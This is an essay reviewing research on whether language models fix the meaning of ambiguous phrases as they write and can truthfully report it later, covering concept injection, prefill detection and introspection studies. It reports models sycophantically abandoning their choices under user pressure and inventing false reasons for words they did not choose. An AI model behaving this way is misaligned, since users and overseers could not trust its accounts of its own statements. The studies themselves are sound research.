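Models may also settle what a whole reply will be about. G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *From Simulation to Enaction* with a form of resampling. They wrote eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and generated 50 replies to each from a base model and from its post-trained version. (*Post-training* is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.) For every request, the post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics, and its most common topic came up more often than the base model's did. G. and Lindsey conclude that post-trained models commit to a topic before writing the first token.

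The concentration alone doesn't show that the model had settled on a reading before writing, just as a 90% share doesn't establish a reading. The model may have had a strong preference and still made the choice while writing.

A second experiment gives some further support. The researchers began the model's reply with a few words on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is", and measured how uncertain the model was about each token that followed. The post-trained model was more uncertain when the request had left the choice of food open than when it had asked for a description of haggis. The same happened with all eight topics, but the base model showed the opposite pattern. The post-trained model's result would be expected if the supplied opening conflicted with a topic it had already settled on.

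But the opening would also be surprising to a model that merely tended to choose other foods. G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens make a model less certain about what comes next. Their tests of whether models recognise planted openings, discussed in a later section, are more direct evidence on whether the model had stored a topic. However, they used short, simple prompts and models much less capable than the leading ones.

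### Is a topic or a rhyme word a referent?

A plan to write "rabbit" specifies a word, and the starving rabbit in the poem isn't any particular animal. A plan to write "bank" might not specify which kind of bank the sentence is about. So even a model that reliably planned its rhymes might choose its words without settling what they refer to.

A topic comes closer to settling the reading. If a model has settled on haggis as its topic and writes "It is an acquired taste", "it" very probably refers to haggis. But a topic can leave a particular phrase ambiguous. The topic of her retirement includes both the firm and the retiring executive, so it doesn't determine which of them was in a strong position. A narrower plan, such as describing the firm's healthy finances in the next sentence, would help.

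There is little evidence that models plan ordinary prose in that much detail. As a comparison for their poems, Ma and Rui trained probes on general text. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they were about as accurate as a method based only on word frequency. This doesn't rule out a plan for the subject of the next sentence, because the probes tested only for exact words.

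### Linking names to facts

To write a coherent paragraph about several people, a model has to keep track of which facts belong to whom. Researchers call this *entity binding*. Given the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model has to link Ann to pie to answer "Who loves pie?"

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified three ways in which models find the right answer. They gave a model two similar texts:

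- First text: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Second text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activations at the end of the second question into the model as it processed the first. The answer then depended on what those activations contained:

| What the copied activations contain | Answer to the first question |
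|---|---|
| The position of the right pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

Without any copying, the answer would be "tea". The nine models tested used a mixture of all three methods. With 20 pairs, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the position signal spread over several neighbouring pairs. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system for longer texts, in which the model's activations form a rough grid with a cell for each combination of a person and a relation. Changing the activations in this grid changed the models' answers.

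Suppose a model writes "Priya emailed Elena because she had found the error." "She" could refer to either woman, and the model may link finding the error to Priya, to Elena or to neither. If its representation of that fact carries Priya's position or points to her name, the model has selected a referent within the text, even if it never writes "I mean Priya". But if the signal is spread over both women, as it was over neighbouring pairs in the long lists, the model may have only a preference for one of them.

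In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) found an *attention head* in Qwen3-1.7B that connects pronouns to the people they refer to. An attention head is one of the parallel attention calculations in each layer. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", this head connected "he" to John and "her" to Mary. Other heads attended to the possible referents just before the model wrote its next pronoun. If that pronoun was "them", these heads attended to both Mary and her sister.

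The next word could also be "her", which could refer to either woman, but Dang and colleagues studied only the choice between singular and plural. Their result for "them" shows why attention alone might not reveal whether the model has settled on one reading. Attention to both women could mean that the model is referring to both or that it hasn't decided between them.

A model can also hold information about two people at once without using all of it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in turn. At the end of a sentence about one character, they could read that character's main trait from the activations, and usually the previous character's trait as well. The model stored the two in different ways. It used information about the previous character to answer questions such as who came after Alice, but not questions such as which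 character was tall. So detecting information about Elena in the activations at "she" wouldn't show that the model took Elena to be the one who found the error.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested models on a related problem. After "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks", most of the models they tested, including GPT-4o, struggled to say what Bob prepares, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. The leading models may therefore keep track of people in ways that don't show up in experiments on smaller models.

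Some researchers have asked models what a pronoun refers to. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compared sentences whose meaning pointed to one person with sentences where "he" or "she" could be either of two. People's answers differed markedly between the two kinds of sentence, but those of the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, differed much less. The models may favour one person even when nothing supports the choice, or the question itself may have affected their answers. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025), which reports mixed results for models with 7 to 8 billion weights, also warns that answers to prompts may not reflect what a model represents internally.

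*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an experiment on binding that suggests a better test. Researchers gave a model two pairs of a name and a fact, then repeated one of the names. At that name, they subtracted the average activation pattern for the first pair, added the one for the second, and checked whether the model now gave the other person's fact. Doing the same at "she" would show whether the continuations switch from Priya to Elena.

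Adding Elena's pattern might create a preference where there was none, so a switch wouldn't prove that the model had meant Priya. Removing Priya's pattern without adding Elena's would be more informative. This should weaken the link between "she" and Priya if the model had made one, and make little difference otherwise.

### Four types of expression

Models are most likely to settle on one reading when the word is a homonym. In a report of a cricket match, the words before "bat" already favour the sports equipment, and the study of ambiguous word pairs shows that models use such differences in context. If the earlier words fit both senses, the best evidence so far suggests that models lean towards the more common one.

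With a pronoun, much depends on how many people it could refer to. If the text mentions only one woman, she is the obvious referent of "she". If it mentions two, the model could use binding to choose between them, but the experiments don't show whether it does. The sentence about the chief executive raises a similar problem, because the model could link being in a strong position to either the woman or the company. Tests of binding may therefore suit that sentence better than tests of homonyms.

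When a model writes a general term such as "fruit", it probably hasn't settled on a particular fruit. If it writes "Add some fruit" and later says that it meant mango, it probably settled on mango only later, unless the recipe already pointed to mango. The small models' treatment of "papango" is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence about large models.

Vague descriptions are harder to judge because none of these experiments tested them. A model that writes "the firm's recent problems" may have settled on the firm's difficulties as a topic without settling which ones it means. If a user asks whether that includes the lawsuit, the model may have to decide then, just as the host who said every beer was in the bucket has to decide about the bottle in the fridge.

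## Do models clarify their own words consistently?

If a model writes "the firm's recent problems" and a user asks which ones it meant, it will probably name some. Without looking inside the model, researchers can check whether it names the same ones each time. A more direct test would be to have a model write an ambiguous sentence, ask what it meant, resample its continuations of the sentence, and compare the answer with the reading that most of them fit. No published study seems to have done this with a model's own pronouns, names or descriptions. The broader question of how models respond when users query their answers has also had little attention. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, knew of no earlier systematic work on how models handle repair over several turns.

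The nearest studies had models continue number sequences, give facts about ambiguous names, or interpret pronouns in sentences that other people wrote.

### Continuing a sequence and naming its rule

The sequence 7, 11, 15 can continue in more than one way. The rule 4x + 3 produces these numbers when x is 1, 2 and 3, and the next number is 19. The bitwise OR of 3x and 3 produces them when x is 2, 3 and 4, and the next number is 15 again.

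Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave sequences like this to three OpenAI models. In one conversation, a model supplied the next number. In a separate conversation, it supplied the rule as a line of computer code. The answers were consistent if the rule produced the whole sequence, including the number the model had added. The researchers also estimated how often the answers would match if a model of the same accuracy picked valid answers at random:

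| Model | Consistent answers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

Telling the models to choose randomly when several rules fit made little difference. The models also estimated their own consistency poorly, with the two older ones overestimating it and GPT-4 underestimating it.

The models continued the sequence in one conversation and named the rule in another that contained nothing from the first, so the rule they named couldn't have been a report of the earlier choice. The two answers matched because the same weights, given the same numbers, tended to favour the same rule. The match is therefore not evidence that the models knew which rule they had used. Similarly, a model could name the same referent for an ambiguous phrase every time because its weights favour that referent.

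A consistent answer also doesn't mean that the model had excluded the alternatives. Bartsch and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, the only model whose token probabilities they could see, almost always ranked the other valid continuations above any wrong number.

### Confirming a fact about an ambiguous name

Names are closer to the case of "Smith's 2019 paper". In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 49 names, such as Apple, Jaguar and Disney, that can refer either to a company or to something else. All six models could describe both referents when the request specified which kind of thing was meant.

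The researchers then asked for facts that fit only one referent, such as Apple's founding year or its colour. The models chose the right reading 80% of the time, and 90.5% of the time when the question mentioned the kind of thing the name referred to. Their reading of a name could change with the request. When the models grouped a list of names including Jaguar, Puma and Penguin, they mostly treated the names as animals. But when the researchers asked for "the speed for Jaguar", none of the six models took Jaguar to be the animal.

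In the last part of the study, the researchers asked each model to confirm the facts it had given. If a model had given a birth date for Disney, for example, they asked it whether that was the date of birth of "a person Disney". They asked each question five times and counted a single yes as confirmation. Even so, GPT-3.5 denied all six of the birth dates it had supplied. GPT-4o denied three out of eight, and Llama 3 denied two out of ten.

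To find out why, the researchers asked for explanations. GPT-3.5 said that December 5, 1901 was not Walt Disney's date of birth, and then that he "was actually born on December 5, 1901". It had the right person and date, so it had failed to check a fact rather than reinterpreted the name. Llama 3 made a different kind of mistake when it rejected 1830 as Philips's birth date because Philips was a company, although it had earlier treated Philips as a person. Only this second kind of mistake suggests that the model had changed what it took the name to refer to.

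The published counts combine the two kinds, so they don't show how often the models changed their reading. The instructions also told the models to answer no if they couldn't answer the question, which probably increased the number of denials.

Newer models differ widely in how often they stand by an answer that is still in the conversation. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked five models "Are you sure?" after they solved maths problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, kept about 98% of its correct answers, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 from the same year kept 57%. The older GPT-4o kept about 99%. A model can check a maths answer by reworking the problem, but it can't check which reading of an ambiguous sentence it meant by rereading the sentence.

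### Writing a pronoun and interpreting one

Models often struggled to explain ambiguity in other people's sentences in 2023. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to spell out the possible readings of ambiguous sentences, and human judges accepted only 32% of its attempts.

*Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* compares the words that small models produce with how they interpret pronouns. One of its sentences begins "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent", which could continue with "it" or "them". "It" could refer to the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. If the engineer *detached* the engine, there is no newly joined train. People use "it" more after "attached", but the models preferred "it" more strongly after "detached".

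The researchers then added "the" to the end of the sentences, so that the models had to name an object. After "attached", Qwen2.5-7B gave the whole object, such as the train, an average probability of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the likelier of the two parts. After "detached", it gave the whole object 0.05 and the likelier part 0.21. So when it was writing, the model correctly favoured the whole object after "attached" but not after "detached".

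The results were different when the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B what "it" referred to in the "attached" sentences:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What are all the possible referents? | The models mentioned the whole object in about 11% of cases |
| Which of these objects is the referent? | Aya chose the whole object in 37% of cases and Qwen in 22% |
| Can "it" refer to the whole object? | Aya said yes in 61% of cases and Qwen in 59% |
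| Is "it" ambiguous? | Both always said yes |

The models were much more likely to accept the train as a referent when the question mentioned it. They also called "it" ambiguous in every sentence of this kind, but they seldom picked the option that allowed any of the objects when choosing from a list. A user who asks "Did you mean the train?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "What did you mean?"

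None of these small models was explaining a pronoun it had written. Some of the whole objects also have much more common names than their parts, which may have affected the results.

Writing and interpreting can differ without either being mistaken. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs such as "John infuriated Bill." and "John infuriated Bill. He". People continuing the first choose whom to mention next, while people continuing the second have to decide who "he" is. They pick John more often in the second case than they mention him in the first. This makes sense because English speakers often use pronouns for the subject of the previous sentence, so "he" suggests John.

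In symbols, the probability that "he" refers to John is:

P(John | he) = P(he | John) × P(John) / P(he)

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a writer is equally likely to mention John or Bill next, and uses "he" for John 80% of the time and for Bill 40% of the time. The probability that "he" refers to John is then 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3. A reader who always answers "John" is consistent but wrong about a third of the time. If a model interprets its own pronouns as a reader would, its clarifications could also be consistent but sometimes wrong.

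The models that Lam and colleagues tested reproduced the human pattern only with some prompts. Llama 3.3 70B came close when it had to answer yes or no, while Qwen2.5-32B didn't show the pattern with any of the four prompts.

### "You meant the other one, didn't you?"

A user who asks this tells the model what it meant and also puts some pressure on it to agree. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested these separately. Fifteen models chose the better of two chatbot responses and gave their reasons. In one condition, the user calmly misstated the choice, saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B. In another, the user stated the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.

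Nine of the fifteen models accepted a calmly stated mistake in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in between 4% and 33%. But when the user pressed them to reconsider, the median model yielded 91% of the time. Researchers call this tendency to go along with users *sycophancy*. The median covers only thirteen models because a coding error combined the false statement with the pressure for the other two. That combination most resembles a user asking "You meant the other one, didn't you?", but Wu treated it as a flaw and left it out of the comparison.

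A model that gives in to pressure may simply be changing its verdict, but one that says "Yes, I meant the other one" is making a claim about the past. The models in Wu's experiment could correct the user just by reading their original choice in the transcript. The transcript doesn't show what a model meant by "in a strong position", because the words fit either reading.

Four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the wrong choice when the transcript contained only their choice and not their reasons, which left them less text to check against. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still almost always corrected the user. Models were also more likely to accept the mistake when their preference had been weak, though Wu measured this only indirectly, by whether the model had chosen the response that people preferred.

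Misleading suggestions can also have more effect when there is no definite answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues included some maths problems that leave out information needed to solve them. After answering one of these wrongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 34% to 46% of cases if the user only asked whether it was sure. If the user asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", it corrected itself in 13% of cases and gave a new wrong answer in 39%. A question about an ambiguous phrase resembles these problems in one respect, because the text doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer.

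### Changing the record

Researchers can also change the transcript instead of contradicting it. The choice-blindness experiments similarly handed people photographs they had rejected. In Shkolnikov's games, models repeated both the secret choice planted in the text and the reason given for it. When Shkolnikov let random sampling pick the option, the models' explanations fitted whichever option was picked, although those explanations couldn't have caused a random choice.

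A model may also be more likely to keep an answer that the transcript labels as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer if it could see the answer and the answer was presented as its own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers said that the answer came from another model. In that case, the model changed its answer 33% of the time when it could see the earlier answer and 31% when it couldn't. So if software wrongly labels a sentence as the assistant's own, the model may defend the sentence as though it had written it.

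Suppose a model writes "She left the company in a strong position", which could mean that either the woman or the company was in a strong position. A researcher could add a sentence after it in the model's paragraph, such as "Two rivals had already offered her a seat on the board", and then ask the model which reading it had meant. The added sentence wouldn't affect the model's activations at the ambiguous sentence, because it comes later. If the model's answer was the woman with the added sentence and the company without it, the added sentence would have caused the change.

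Such a result would show that later text can override whatever reading the model had, though the evidence would be weaker if the addition read awkwardly. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes editing a model's input to address the reason it had given for rejecting a candidate. It warns that such an edit also makes the text less natural, which could itself change the model's answer. It also points out that asking again prompts a second decision. The experiment also depends on whether models notice text in their own turn that they didn't write, which the next section discusses.

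### What a consistent answer can show

Inconsistent clarifications don't prove that the model had no settled reading, because chance plays a part in each reply. Suppose a model gives "the company" a probability p and "the woman" the remaining 1 − p. If the software samples two replies from the same point, the chance that they agree is:

p² + (1 − p)²

If a model picks the company with probability 0.8, two independently sampled replies will agree with probability 0.68. They will therefore conflict about a third of the time, even though the company is clearly the more probable answer. But if the software always picks the most probable answer, a probability of only 51% will produce the same reply every time. How consistent a model looks therefore depends partly on how the software samples its replies.

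Models can answer inconsistently when asked repeatedly who someone else's pronoun refers to. *Correct-Detect* asked models three times who "he" or "she" was in each sentence, with five possible answers ranging from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for 43% of the clear sentences and 40% of the ambiguous ones. As in the number game, the differences came mostly from sampling.

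Sampling can even produce an answer to which the model gives a lower probability. Shkolnikov showed models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. In most cases, the sampling settings ruled out a false answer. Where they allowed one, about a fifth of the replies were false, and some of these came from models that had given the true answer a higher probability. The probabilities a model gives to "the company" and "the woman" are therefore more informative than a single reply.

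Developers can also train models to be consistent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour matches what it does in other conversations. For example, if a model describes which requests about discrimination it will refuse, the description should predict its refusals. *Position* (2026) argues for making this kind of consistency a training goal. It would also be useful for clarifications, because a user who is told that "from 2019" described the backups wants the other nine steps to follow the same reading. But training could achieve this by making the way the model usually uses words match the way it usually interprets them, without making its answers depend on anything that happened when it wrote the words.

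A better behavioural test would compare the model with another model. Researchers could collect many ambiguous passages that the first model has written and resample its continuations to see which interpretation they usually fit. They could then ask both models which interpretation the passage intended. If the original model's answers matched its own continuations no better than the other model's did, the test would give no evidence that it had information other readers lacked. If they matched better, the model might still only be good at predicting what it tends to write. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the model's internal state at the ambiguous phrase while leaving the words the same.

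## Do clarifications draw on the model's earlier internal states?

Suppose someone edits a chat so that the assistant seems to have blurted out "bread", and then asks whether it meant to say that. Lindsey contrasts two ways the model could arrive at an answer. It could work out from the text what it would have said, without using its earlier prediction, or it could use that prediction, which remains in the stored results of its earlier computation. Lindsey treats these as the ends of a spectrum, because a model can draw on any state between the raw words and a nearly finished prediction.

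When a user asks what a model meant by "She left the company in a strong position", the model has the same range of sources. It could draw on the words themselves, on an internal state that already links the strong position to the company, or on a plan to describe the company's finances next. The closer the source is to whatever guided the writing, the more the answer resembles a report.

### A word the model didn't choose

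Text that someone else has placed in the assistant's turn is called a *prefill*. Lindsey used prefills to test how Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, decides whether it meant to say something:

1. The user shows the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind.
2. The researcher forces the answer to be a randomly chosen word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

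Opus 4.1 normally called the forced word an accident, which was correct. Lindsey then used *concept injection*, which adds the activation pattern for a known concept to the model's internal state. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" at the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced word, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say that it had meant "bread".

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model disowned the word. One control used no injection, and another injected the pattern for an unrelated word to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The model disowned the word less often with the matching pattern than in either control, but only when the pattern was injected in layers slightly past the middle of the model. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

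The timing of the injection also mattered. Adding the pattern after the forced word, at the tokens of the user's later question, didn't produce a similar reduction. So the idea of bread had to be active before the word appeared, not just while the model was answering.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a forced word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it confidently gave a fairly plausible reason. With "bread", it began a justification, recognised that this was bizarre, and backed away from it. Neither explanation mentioned the real cause, the injection. Similarly, if a model clarifies, "I meant the company, because I was about to discuss its debts", its choice of reading might depend on an earlier state while the reason is invented.

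The experiment shows that a model's claims about what it meant can depend on its internal states from before the words appeared. But the model's claim that it meant "bread" was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word and the injected state played no part in producing it. In Lindsey's terms, the claim was grounded but not accurate, and a report has to be both.

It is also unclear how much the model relied on its earlier internal states. The injection may have created something like a plan to say "bread", which the model later detected. Or it may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that the word was unsurprising when the model worked out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection hadn't replaced the text, but it may still have affected how the model understood it.

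### Changing only the stored states

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injected concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time, and they almost never claimed to notice one when there was none. A clarification has to depend on an earlier internal state, but the injection continued while the models replied, so they could have been responding to their current state.

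Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed this possibility in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model computed the key-value cache for the first turn of a conversation. They then added a second turn asking whether the model had detected an injection, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not have inferred the injection from the transcript.

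In some versions, the conversation also included a document explaining how a model can use stored results from earlier tokens, along with a summary of Lindsey's findings. The document made a large difference:

| Conversation | Probability of "yes" without injection | Probability of "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The probability of a yes stayed below 1% when there was no injection, so the document didn't simply encourage the model to say yes. Injections hardly affected responses to factual questions with clear answers, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. But responses to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions they shifted more than responses to the question about injections. Some of the effect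 may therefore come from the model being less certain in general.

Changes in wording had large, unpredictable effects. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent, the model was right up to 84% of the time, and it did best when the conversation contained meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. So a model that answers "Which did you mean?" without using a stored state might use that state if the user worded the question differently.

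To answer a clarification question, a model also needs to know *which* reading it had. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested something similar by injecting one of nine concepts and asking the model to pick it from a numbered list. They shuffled the list, so a mere tendency to say "love" couldn't produce the right number. They then calculated the *mutual information* between the injected concept C and the model's guess G:

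I(C; G) = H(C) − H(C | G)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the guess, and H(C | G) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With nine equally likely concepts, H(C) is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Guesses that always identified the concept would provide all 3.17 bits, and random guesses would provide none.

When the prompt correctly described the injection, the guesses carried 0.61 bits of information without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 combinations of prompt and document gave 1.66 bits, about half the maximum. With that combination, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but it never identified cats or bread. The researchers obtained these guesses by converting the activations at a late layer into predicted words. The signal weakened in the final layers, so the model's actual replies would contain less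 of it.

These results make it more plausible that models can report their earlier states. A concept present only in the stored states of an earlier turn affected a later answer, and the stored information was often detailed enough to distinguish one concept from another. But the concepts were added artificially, and a natural preference for one reading of a sentence might leave a much weaker trace.

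### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect an injection without having reliable access to its content. They tested two large open models on 821 concepts:

| Highest rate at any layer | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |

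Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none. But 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should often have been related to it. Instead, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald also separated detection from naming by stopping the injection before the model replied. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. So the continuing injection had probably produced some of the correct names by pushing the model to talk about the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the distinction with evidence that Gemma 3 27B detected injections and named the injected concepts through largely different mechanisms.

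A model that only detects that something is unusual might be able to respond "I didn't mean to write that" to a prefill, but it couldn't use that signal to report whether it meant the company or the woman. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their model could often tell the concepts apart after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald respond that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

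Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets an even stricter standard by requiring an introspecting model to represent something *about* its own state, such as "my answer was a guess", and not merely to be affected by that state. It also compares injections with ordinary text telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. The tested models often mistook the text for an injection, even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. This suggests that they were detecting irregularity in general.

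A clarification can be a report without meeting this standard. If a state linking the strong position to the firm persists and leads the model to answer "the company", the answer depends on the earlier reading whether or not the model represents that state as its own. Similarly, a person can report what they meant by saying "I meant the piano" without thinking about their earlier state of mind. So the persistence that Lederman and Mahowald consider too little for introspection may be enough for a report, provided the state was the model's reading of the phrase.

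Yes-or-no questions are a poor way to test whether small models can detect injections into their internal states. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes to anything, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. This increase was almost exactly as large as the increase for the question about injections, so the bias explained the model's apparent success at detecting them. Lindsey had checked Opus 4.1 for this bias and found none.

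Hahami and colleagues then asked Llama which of ten sentences had received the injection, so a bias towards answering yes couldn't help it. Llama answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in the early layers. A test of clarifications should likewise make the model choose between readings instead of asking it to confirm one.

Finding a trace of an earlier state also doesn't show that a clarification draws on it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that later tokens contain information about where an injection took place even in untrained networks with random weights. With stronger injections, this information was still recoverable 256 tokens later. A network's design alone can therefore carry such information forward, whether or not a trained model uses it to answer questions.

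*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives an example of information that a model doesn't report. The researchers injected a pattern for pain that changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. Without such training, though, the model reported the state hardly more often when questioned than it did in the controls, with a single excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model could similarly retain a reading of a sentence and still answer a question about it by guessing from the words.

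### Comparing an answer with the request

G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could tell when someone else had written the opening of its reply. They told the model to answer a request and then say whether its answer had been prefilled. In one case, the request left the choice of food open and the prefilled opening was again "Haggis is". The model usually identified such openings as prefilled.

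The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with ones computed from a request to describe haggis. The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model stopped identifying the opening as prefilled. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict had ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. It fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

They could also produce the opposite mistake. When the model had freely chosen another food, giving it the stored states from the haggis request could make it say that its own answer was prefilled. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though not at every point in the conversation.

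The replacement could change the verdict even when it was made after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore compared the answer with the stored states only when it was about to give the verdict, rather than relying on a judgement it had made while writing.

G. and Lindsey also studied a less explicit form of recognition, which is separate from this comparison. Models are less uncertain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The researchers traced part of this difference to activations that represent how surprising each token was. Replacing only those activations and related ones for uncertainty didn't change the verdict, while the rest of the replacement reproduced the full effect.

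G. and Lindsey describe the states at the user's request as holding the model's *intent*, meaning the topic it was going to write about. A simpler explanation is that the replacement states, which came from a request for haggis, may have made the model treat the conversation as if the user had asked for haggis. An answer about haggis would then look normal and one about pizza out of place. Any reader who saw that request would judge the answers the same way, without knowing anything about the model's intentions.

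Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that leading models can sometimes recognise when someone has inserted or edited text in their earlier turns. An experiment on clarifications should therefore let the model write the ambiguous sentence itself. If researchers plant the sentence, the model may disown it, and a false "I meant the company" would be weak evidence of how models clarify their own words.

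### Can another model do as well?

If an experimenter takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up, you can correctly say whether you have a fever, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use this example to argue that an accurate answer caused by the state it describes isn't always introspection. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, whose "lightweight" definition would count the thermometer case as introspection.

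Song and colleagues instead require *privileged access*. On their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model clarifying an earlier statement should therefore identify what it meant better than another model could from the same transcript.

They tested the idea on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and then judged whether their temperature had been high or low. They nearly always said "high" if the researchers had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if they had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models that judged the same sentences did no worse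 than the model that had written them, and neither did better than chance.

Other comparisons between models' knowledge of themselves and outsiders' knowledge of them have had mixed results:

- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models records of their own past behaviour and had them predict how they would behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted their behaviour better than they did.
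- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict either their own behaviour or each other's. Each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other model as to itself.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. This held even when the other models were stronger.
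- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own computations did so more accurately than other models trained for the same task.

None of these studies concerned what a model meant by a phrase, but the last one suggests that training could improve a model's access to what happened inside it. The advantage might also come from the similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains, since more similar models gave better explanations.

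Through replay, a model can recreate its earlier states from the transcript. A second copy of the model can do this just as easily, so the first copy has no advantage over it. The comparison therefore has to be with a different model, but then the first model may do better only because it is good at predicting its own habits.

### A test with an ambiguous sentence

None of the experiments above involves asking a model which reading of its own ambiguous phrase it meant. The following test would, and it would combine their methods with the resampling described earlier. It needs access to the model's activations, so outside researchers would have to use a model with downloadable weights.

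The researchers first have the model write many short paragraphs that end with sentences like "She left the company in a strong position". They keep 200 that human readers find ambiguous. For each paragraph, they then do the following:

1. **Resample the continuation.** They stop after the ambiguous sentence, generate 100 continuations and note which reading most of them fit. They then use the earlier check with an unambiguous sentence to discard paragraphs whose topic alone explains the result. Half of the final 200 should lean towards each reading, so that a model that always says "the company" is right only half the time.
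2. **Ask a neutral question.** In a copy of the conversation, they ask what the model meant and offer the two readings as lettered options in random order. They record the probability of each letter instead of sampling a reply.
3. **Ask a leading question.** In another copy, the user calmly suggests the reading that the model didn't choose, as in "You meant that she was in a strong position, didn't you?" As a control, the user suggests the reading it did choose. Wu used a similar control by correctly restating a model's choice without any pressure.
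4. **Ask a second model.** A model from a different family reads the same transcript and answers the neutral question.
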